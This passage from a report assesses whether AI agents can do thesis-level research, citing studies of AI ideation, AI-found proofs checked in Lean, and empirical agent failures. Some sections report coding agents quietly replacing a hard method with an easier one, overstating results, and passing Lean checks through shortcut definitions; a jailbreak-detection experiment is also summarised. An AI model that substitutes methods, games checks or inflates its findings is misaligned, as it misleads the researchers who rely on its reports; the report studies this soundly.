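ResearchAgent rejects nearly everything and ScholarEval, at its default setting, rejects nothing, so neither's verdict is much help in judging a particular idea. ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, matches each with similar claims in earlier papers, and gives the whole list of matches to a stronger model for a verdict. When that model received only the most similar abstracts instead of the list, its false alarm rate on later-published ideas rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. CoI-Agent does about as well as ClaimNov overall but costs more to run.

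These results somewhat overstate how well the checks work, because a real search has to find the original among millions of papers, not 20. Liu and colleagues also tested 160 papers for which a peer reviewer had named an earlier work that already made one of the claims. ClaimNov ranked that earlier work first in only 21% of cases, and a simple measure of text similarity did so in 37%, even though each pool again held only about 20 papers. Good checks can therefore recognise a copy when they are given the original, but they are much worse at identifying the earlier work a specialist would name.

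Somebody who receives an AI proposal can do much the same thing by hand. They first have to remove the proposal's invented names and acronyms, since nobody else will have used them. They should then make each claim short enough to search for, using the vocabulary of neighbouring fields as well as its own. Ten minutes of a specialist's time is probably still more useful than an automatic check.

### Ideas before and after somebody carries them out

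The best-known evidence that AI has good research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford. They had specialists in language technology and an AI agent write research proposals on the same seven topics, 49 per group, and put all the proposals into a uniform style. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each proposal rated the AI ideas as more novel than the specialists' and slightly less feasible.

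*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the agent in this comparison searched the literature and generated a large number of ideas, from which the researchers selected some, whereas each human contributed one. This is a fair test of what such a system can deliver, but weak evidence that a typical AI idea is better than a typical expert idea.

A proposal also doesn't show whether the idea works in practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, therefore recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them one idea each, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from humans. The researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

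| Score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with 43 projects the final differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Scores before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly correlated, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Reviewers' enthusiasm for a proposal is therefore poor evidence that the project will work.

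The agent in these experiments ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are out of date. Later studies are larger but have different designs. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the central puzzle from each preprint in a large recent set, asked 26 language models for hypotheses, and sent a selection of the hypotheses to the preprints' authors. They collected usable ratings from 5,259 scientists.

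They found that models almost never hypothesised that an expected effect is absent, a weakness that is easy to overlook when reading a single proposal. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those cases none of the models proposed such a hypothesis. A thesis can rest on showing that a widely expected effect does not exist, and an agent left to itself would rarely propose such a thesis.

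Bao and colleagues also compared the scientists' ratings with those of AI judges. The correlation never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The AI judges rated nearly everything as fairly good and considered AI hypotheses more novel than the authors' own (7.3 points to 6.2 in one case, 6.7 to 4.4 in another). The scientists' ratings did not support that preference. These judges were models from 2025, and a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences did considerably better, so models can learn some of this judgment. Still, an AI judge's praise for an AI idea should count for little until someone has shown that that particular judge agrees with experts.

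AI systems look stronger when the question is fixed and the task is to build a theory. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars. All of them had to predict which features of an academic paper go together with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to explain why.

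On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero is chance, individual models and humans predicted the main factors for race about equally well (0.42 and 0.41), and the models did slightly better for gender (0.62 and 0.58). For pairs of factors that work in combination, the models scored 0.40 on race and the humans scored 0.13, while both were near chance on gender.

Raters who did not know the source preferred the AI theories, which contained more causal paths and more hidden variables. This added complexity was not associated with better predictions, so theories that impress by being elaborate call for caution. However, the models revised theories to account for new evidence more readily than the scholars did, which is a useful trait in a researcher.

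### Agents that choose their own questions

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol choose the question and reported every run, not only the best. The agent's instructions suggested societal problems to study with open data and described a procedure: list recent technologies, look for decisions they make possible outside computer science, write at least twelve questions, check prior work and pick one. A different model criticised the five best candidates.

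In October 2026, all five runs produced a complete paper without any scientific input from a person. The agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to choose each topic. One paper examined whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water patterns. Another examined how much published weather forecasts reveal about the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together.

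Two AI reviewers, from different companies than the agent, scored the papers out of 5. Their averages were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. No human expert rated the papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, which may have made them harsher, though the AI judges in Bao and colleagues' study were too generous to AI ideas. The scores are therefore rough, and the large gap between correctness and novelty is more informative than the exact numbers.

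The agent's choice of topic depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In an earlier development run limited to computer science, 7 of 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication. The instructions had imposed these constraints on the run itself, so the agent seems to have drawn its topics from its own working conditions. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a hint about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned society. The critic raised over 20 points in every run and improved the comparisons and measurements, but it never changed the agent's choice of question.

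A much larger experiment suggests the same. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, in which 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. The operators chose broad topics and paid for the computing. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models.

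Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with matched human preprints, without seeing who wrote them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.0 points higher for rigour, 0.4 lower for novelty and 0.3 lower for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which ran a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

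The gap is much wider in a closer comparison. The agents' largest line of work was continual learning, which means training a model on new material without it losing what it learned before. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method. For the agents' studies, the figures were 20% and 11%. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves.

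This comparison favors the humans because conferences select for new methods and reject most submissions, while the agents' studies were not selected this way. The novelty gap was small in the preprint comparison, where the human papers are closer to ordinary research. The true gap between agents and average researchers probably falls between these two results. Even so, when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

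### Whether AI ideas crowd together

A model can give one user a good proposal and give every other user the same one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that scoring the novelty of one idea at a time cannot reveal this. Fujimura's five runs had no access to each other's output, yet four of them chose studies that use the same kind of satellite data, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands.

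To measure crowding, Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents sets of five related papers from 155 research areas and collected 219,655 ideas. They turned each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. Within a research area, AI ideas were on average 7.5% closer together than human papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Four of the five models were small, but the gap in breadth between AI ideas and human papers was largest for the fifth, GPT-5.4.

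AI ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did, but this result is less convincing. The agents had to build on all five starting papers, whereas a human paper only had to cite one of them, perhaps in passing, so some of the difference would appear even if agents and humans were equally adventurous.

Bao and colleagues' results were more encouraging. Older chat models produced tightly clustered hypotheses, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced hypotheses as diverse as the human authors'. The two studies probably disagree because Bao and colleagues supplied the puzzle and asked only for possible answers, while the agents in the other study also had to come up with the question. Li and colleagues also supplied the question, but still found human theories more diverse. This diversity helped when they averaged each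 group's predictions of the main factors for race. The humans scored 0.58 and the models 0.48, although individual humans and models had scored equally well.

A reader with one proposal can test its originality most simply by running the agent several times from scratch with the same instructions. If the agent keeps proposing the same topic, other people's agents are probably proposing it too.

### Most human theses are incremental too

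One could reply that few doctoral students invent anything either, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides direct evidence for this. In this benchmark of eight AI research problems, models and human experts design experiments and a separate agent runs them. An AI labeller with web access sorted the submitted solutions into four classes: "tuned" (an existing recipe with adjusted settings), "composed" (known parts in a new combination), "modified" (at least one known part with a changed structure) and "invented" (at least one part that does not exist in the literature).

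None of the 540 labelled AI solutions, and none of the human experts' solutions, was classed as invented. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The more successful AI runs also consisted mostly of composed solutions. The experts had at most five days per problem, so the result does not show what they could invent in three years, but it does suggest that requiring invention is an unfair test of whether AI can do ordinary research.

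The reply is largely convincing on novelty. A new application of existing knowledge meets the British standard, and current agents can produce one. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that incremental advances make up most of science and that agents can already do much of this work in theoretical fields. They gave groups of agents only a scope and a standing instruction to make progress, and within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September. They had not established how much of the agents' work was new, and estimated that a full review would take them months.

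The comparison with an incremental thesis is weaker on importance, because such a thesis usually belongs to a research programme in which somebody wants the next step, and the supervisor often knows who. The agents in the 35 laboratories produced many careful diagnoses that led to no method. *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, in Science News, quotes a similar complaint that the AI-written papers at a conference were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

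One paper at the same conference was a counterexample. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelance marketplace Upwork, described the kinds of problems her company deals with to ChatGPT and asked for paper ideas. One of its suggestions, about using AI reasoning in a job marketplace, became one of the conference's three top papers. ChatGPT proposed the idea, but Terragni had told it which problems mattered to somebody, as a supervisor would tell a new student.

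## Doing the work where a computer can check it: mathematics and theory

AI systems now do original research at the highest level when somebody supplies the problem and a computer can check the answer. Between August and December 2026, they proved, or helped prove, several results that mathematicians had sought for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. This is the strongest evidence that AI can do the central work of a doctorate, although nearly all the questions were already famous and an expert steered some of the work.

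### How a proof assistant works

Most of these results come with a proof in Lean, the proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic. A Lean proof is computer code that spells out every step, including those an ordinary paper leaves for its readers to fill in. Lean breaks the code down into elementary deductions, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier deductions. If one doesn't, Lean reports an error and shows what remains to be proved. New proofs can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in a shared library called mathlib.

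This removes much of what makes long work hard for agents. In Ord's model, an agent can finish a thesis only if it catches nearly all of its fatal errors. The kernel catches every invalid deduction without an expert. Agents can therefore split a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and work on them separately. Once a lemma passes, other agents can use it without reading its proof, and failed attempts waste only computing time. The kernel does not help agents decide which lemmas are worth proving.

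AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model translated an existing proof rather than discovering a new one, following an account of the proof from 1995.

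### What a checked proof guarantees

A proof that passes the kernel can still prove the wrong thing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in his Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean compiles it anyway, and the mistake would come to light only when somebody tried to prove the statement.

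A mistake that makes a statement too easy does more harm than one in the other direction, because the easy statement has a valid proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a theorem in kinetic theory about a class of functions that, as defined in the code, contained only the zero function. Lean accepted the theorem, but a human reviewer noticed that it was empty. They also mention a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

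Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the claim in words? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean has had at least one such bug.

Often the important question is whether the Lean code states the same theorem as the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but somebody who reads that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three other papers, none of which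 had Lean code.

Anyone who receives a Lean proof from an agent should start by reading the statement and the definitions it depends on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but they can still be long. In October, the company Axiom Math formalised the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

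### An amateur's prompt and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. Mathematicians understand some of the zeros completely, and the hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros lie on a single line, called the critical line. Mathematicians have not been able to prove this, but by 2020 they had proved that at least about 42% of the remaining zeros lie there.

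In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's account, reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 subagents (agents started by another agent), which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, made thousands of numerical tests against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The effort used 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words.

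Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, though it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. The previous record was 41.6%, and mathematicians had added only 0.8 percentage points in 37 years. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper and wrote a concise version for experts, two outside specialists examined it, and Claude produced a Lean proof. Other researchers later reached the same bounds by a different method.

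Claude made the discovery autonomously, since Sumner contributed no mathematics, but it relied heavily on other people's research. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying the zeros that required assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Several mathematicians had recently found ways to use these methods without that assumption, and Claude built on their papers and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Every specialist in the field had access to the same literature, but none had got this far with it.

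Lean was used only at the end. During the search, Claude used quicker checks, such as comparing a formula with zeros at known positions. These checks can't prove a result, but they can rule out a wrong idea before an agent spends a day on it. Many fields without a proof assistant have similar checks, such as a simulation or a special case with a known answer.

### Ten thousand agents and the equations of fluid flow

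The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force drives the fluid.

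Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens, over 4,000 times as many as in the zeta run. If all of them ran throughout, that amounts to a century of continuous work by one agent. Formalising the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. An outside estimate puts the price for a customer at between several million and ten million dollars.

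Other people were already close to the result. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct singularities with a rough force. Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method builds a flow in stages. Each stage adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower parts of the flow amplify exponentially until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next stage. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked for about a year with Claude and OpenAI's agent Codex, extended this method to smooth forces. They posted Lean-checked proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement.

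Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing about their progress. OpenAI says that it investigated and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Even if OpenAI got no mathematical ideas from them, a rumour of their progress would have helped. A researcher who knows that a problem is within reach, as an exam candidate does, can justify spending far more on it.

The 166-page written report also needs separate checking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the report's argument is correct, and most mathematicians would read the report to learn why the theorem is true.

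By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove that a singularity can form without any external force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. This proof also has a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one of several that specialists expected to work. The strategy is to compute a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. In this case, people had already outlined the approach, and the difficulty was in carrying it out.

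### From the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie within a vertical strip, and the full Riemann hypothesis places them on the critical line down its middle. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they keep at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges. Number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

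The AI proof combines known ideas in a way nobody had thought of, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Some of its techniques come from Radziwiłł and another number theorist, Alexander Dunn, who have both been working to understand it. Torres notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI announced that day came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for human guidance during the work.

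About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in a much closer collaboration. Alpöge works at Anthropic and used an internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note about who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that both appear in a simplified version of the problem, and he identified the setting in the full problem that most resembles that version. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

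Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields long ago. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to $X$ the chain should have length $\sqrt{X}$. A sum over the first million numbers would use a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

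His timeline covers the 41 days from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Few people expected the proof. In August, Anthropic had not expected the techniques behind the zeta result to lead to one, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Immediately before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035.

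Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, almost seven times as many as in mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions within about a day. Matching the formal statement to the hypothesis was easy for once, because mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so an invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw that they all share. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

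Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version that also passed. It is less than a sixth the length of the Kepler proof. Nobody has yet finished an account of the proof that a person can read from start to end.

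A human attempt shows how much formal checking matters. Torres reports that on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in the argument with the help of AI models.

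### A five-page counterexample

AI proofs can be short. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, nearly every point moves, but the rotation maps the axis onto itself, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space must also map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself.

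Claude's paper constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article from Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper is a very good example of the short mathematics thesis that QAA allows for.

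### Agents with a field and no problem

All these systems started from a particular problem or ran at a large AI company, and most did both. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran an experiment at Purdue University in which the agents used ordinary subscriptions and had to find their own problems.

Gusev and Bernal Neira described a scope, either one topic, such as a family of optimisation algorithms for quantum computers, or a whole field. They gave the agents computing tools and access to papers, most of which the agents collected themselves. Then they asked for original, correct and substantial contributions and told the agents not to stop. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and agents running on one company's models checked the work of agents running on the other's. The two researchers decided when to ask for a paper or a Lean proof, but supplied no scientific ideas and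 corrected no science.

Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000. By late September 2026 the agents had produced the following.

| Area | Potential papers | Of which complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 | 937 |
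| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Heterogeneous catalysis | 8 proposed experimental programmes | none | 33 |

Many of the drafts sharpen known results. One concerns how large a heat reservoir has to be for a system of size $N$, at the point where two phases coexist, to behave as if the reservoir were infinite. Earlier work had shown that a reservoir of order $N^2$ is enough. According to the draft, the exact scale is $N^{3/2}$ for the systems it covers. Ignoring constant factors, that means a million instead of a hundred million for $N = 10{,}000$. Specialists would recognise this useful improvement as normal progress.

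Other drafts are more ambitious. In one, the agents claim to disprove a published conjecture about approximating products of variables, and in another they claim to resolve three conjectures about combining quadratic inequalities. They also report that a posted analysis of a quantum algorithm fails in two places. They proved the main results on products of variables and on the quantum algorithm in Lean, along with two of the three conjectures about quadratic inequalities.

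The checking lags far behind the writing. The agents corrected some of their own errors, including major ones, before either researcher looked at the work. But Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet compared the Lean statements with what the drafts claim, so Buzzard's question of whether the two match was still open for every draft. Based on a partial reading, they consider most of the material solid research of ordinary importance.

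They also think that supervision had been holding the agents back. Earlier in the year they built tools that let them direct the research and check each result before the work moved on, but these never produced anything worth judging. When they stepped aside, they had results within a day. The models also improved over those months, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better models from that of less supervision. It is at least evidence that current agents can work without daily supervision in these fields.

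### How much of a thesis this covers

British universities expect a thesis to make an original contribution that merits publication, and several of these results go far beyond that. The literature contained no proof of them, and the checks leave no serious doubt that they are correct. AI systems can therefore find new mathematics, so something else must stop them from writing a mathematics thesis.

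Generations of mathematicians had already stated the famous problems exactly, agreed that they mattered and built many of the tools for solving them. A doctoral student who starts from scratch has none of this help, although one whose supervisor suggests a promising conjecture has some. The Purdue agents had less help because they chose their own problems, but they often chose published conjectures and bounds.

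Claude's work on the zeta function falls between solving a given problem and choosing one. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude proved a different theorem instead. Doctoral students often do this, and it takes some judgement to recognise which related result is within reach. However, the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line was already a well-known record, so Claude did not have to work out for itself that the result would matter to anyone.

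The need for expert guidance is harder to assess. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the starting ideas and the setting, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found them alone. But the zeta run had no mathematical guidance, and it succeeded after 650 failures. Perhaps guidance matters most on the hardest problems, where there are too many plausible directions to try them all. If so, how much guidance a project needs will depend on its difficulty and the computing budget, and will change with each new model.

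Announcements also make AI seem to succeed more often than it does, because companies publicise the problems they solve and seldom list their failed attempts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 project that ran an AI system on 700 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. It flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that the project graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries of known results. Those models are now out of date, and GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil did far better on First Proof's fixed set of problems in October. Still, anyone who gives an agent an open problem should expect a success rate closer to those on fixed tests than to the one that announcements suggest.

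The most important consideration in choosing a project for an AI system is probably whether the answer can be stated exactly in advance. If it can, the agent can fail thousands of times with little harm, companies can train models on similar tasks, and the person who commissioned the work can concentrate on reading the statement instead of the proof. Theoretical chapters in physics, economics or computer science often meet this condition. Empirical chapters usually don't, because a computer can confirm that the analysis ran but not that the data mean what the author thinks they mean.

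## Doing the work where no computer can check it: experiments and data

Empirical researchers draw conclusions from observations, such as measurements, interviews or hospital records. Agents do well at the parts of this work that a program can check, such as writing the analysis code, fixing it when it crashes and producing a table of results. They are much less reliable at noticing when a study that ran without errors doesn't answer its question. The newest models describe their own work more honestly than the models of mid-2026 did, but in an October 2026 test on real follow-up projects, none of them met all the conditions scientists had set.

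### Mistakes that give no error message

Most empirical studies have the same six parts: designing a study that could answer the question, gathering data, choosing controls (the cases to compare against), running the study, analysing the results and interpreting them. For each part, the table gives one mistake that would stop a program and one that wouldn't.

| Part | Stops the program | Gives no error message |
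|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing | The study measures something other than what the question is about |
| Data | A file is missing | Some weights are in pounds and others in kilograms |
| Controls | The control group is empty | The controls differ from the treated cases in some other way |
| Running | The computer runs out of memory | The program skips some of the planned runs |
| Analysis | The code divides by zero | The researcher tries twenty tests and reports the best one |
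| Interpretation | Nothing | The conclusion goes further than the result |

Suppose an agent is given the records of 1,000 hip surgery patients and asked whether early physiotherapy shortens hospital stays. It compares the 500 patients who had early physiotherapy with the 500 who didn't. The first group stayed 5 days on average and the second 8.2 days. The code runs without errors, the difference is too large to be chance, and the agent reports that early physiotherapy shortens stays by more than three days.

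In this invented hospital, physiotherapy has no effect on length of stay. The physiotherapists treat only patients who can stand, and those patients go home after 5 days with or without treatment. Patients who can't stand stay for 9 days. The control group contains 400 of them, plus 100 patients who could stand but missed their session because the hospital was short of staff. Those 100 are the right control group, and they also stayed 5 days on average.

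More data of the same kind would make the problem worse, because the estimate would stay at 3.2 days while its statistical uncertainty shrank. A second agent that reran the code would get the same answer. If the records don't show which patients could stand, an agent may be unable to discover the mistake from them, although any nurse on the ward could explain it in a minute. Readers of a study like this should ask why each member of the control group did not get the treatment.

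### Four attempts and one accepted paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in unusual detail how such mistakes arise. They set up six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent combined two existing papers into a research idea, and the others wrote hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write and run the experiments and then write the text. All these models are from 2025.

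Three of Trehan and Chopra's four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People helped to select the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and edited the text, so the work was at least partly directed, although Trehan and Chopra call the attempts autonomous.

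They describe six failure modes. The first is a bias towards whatever was common in the training data. One project needed software for simulating the card game Hanabi, and the model kept installing an old, unmaintained package. Even after being told to use another package, it attributed unrelated errors to the replacement and put the old one back.

The second failure mode is implementation drift, in which an agent replaces a difficult method with an easier one. In another project, the agents had to test a planning method that searches a tree of possible futures and trains this search together with the model that predicts those futures. Training was so slow that less than 1% of the steps finished in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with a more standard method. The new program was much faster but no longer tested the idea. The evaluation agent noticed the change.

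In the third failure mode, agents lost track of earlier decisions. The coding agent made up experiment settings instead of taking them from the plan, so the researchers could not easily tell what conditions it had used for each experiment. When writing the paper, the agent relied on recent files rather than the original idea, and the paper read like a list of experiments.

Trehan and Chopra call the fourth failure mode overexcitement. In the project that succeeded, a person had to point out that some of the output was unusable and some results were not statistically significant. The first draft still emphasised the positive findings. Claude Code would also describe work as "the first ever paper" in its field, whatever the results were.

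The fifth failure mode is a lack of domain knowledge. It ruined a project to modify Dreamer, a system that learns to act by predicting its surroundings. Dreamer has to learn from the consequences of its own actions, but the agents planned to train it on fixed recordings. Their code also fed it zeros in place of the real rewards. The control, an unmodified Dreamer, scored 95% below established results, but the agents went ahead with the comparison.

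The last failure mode is weak scientific taste. The tree-search project was supposed to show that the new method avoids disastrous moves more often than an existing one. The agents chose a test environment so easy that both methods avoided nearly all disastrous moves, which meant the experiment could not have shown a difference. They also ran it with only one random seed, which leaves no way to tell an effect from luck.

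The outdated Hanabi package caused visible crashes, but an agent can substitute a different method, compare against a broken control or pick a test that is too easy without causing one.

The accepted paper came out of a failed experiment. The agents had proposed a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The method sampled several replies to the same prompt and measured how much their meaning varied, because the agents expected jailbreaks to make a model inconsistent. It missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts. The revision agent then changed the research question to why the method fails. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, and the detector classifies prompts with consistent replies as safe.

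This is what a good researcher would do with a negative result, and it shows that the agents did not always stick to their first idea. But Trehan and Chopra had picked this project because it looked easiest to finish, as it needed mostly data analysis and no complicated new model. They ran only four projects, so their account shows how agents fail but not how often.

### Reproducing published work

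An agent trying to reproduce a published study already has a question and a result to aim for, so reproduction tests measure whether it can carry out the work but leave out most of the design and interpretation. Gusev and Bernal Neira collected the results in the table, except for the NatureBench figure, which comes from *NatureBench* (2026).

| Test | Task | Best result | Date or model |
|---|---|---|---|
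| PaperBench | Reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch | 27% on papers where people scored 41% | Early 2025 |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce results from the published code | 21%, then 78% | 2024, then late 2025 |
| PRBench | Reproduce a physics paper from start to finish | No successes | 2026 |
| NatureBench | Match a published result without seeing the method | 47.8% of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, June 2026 |
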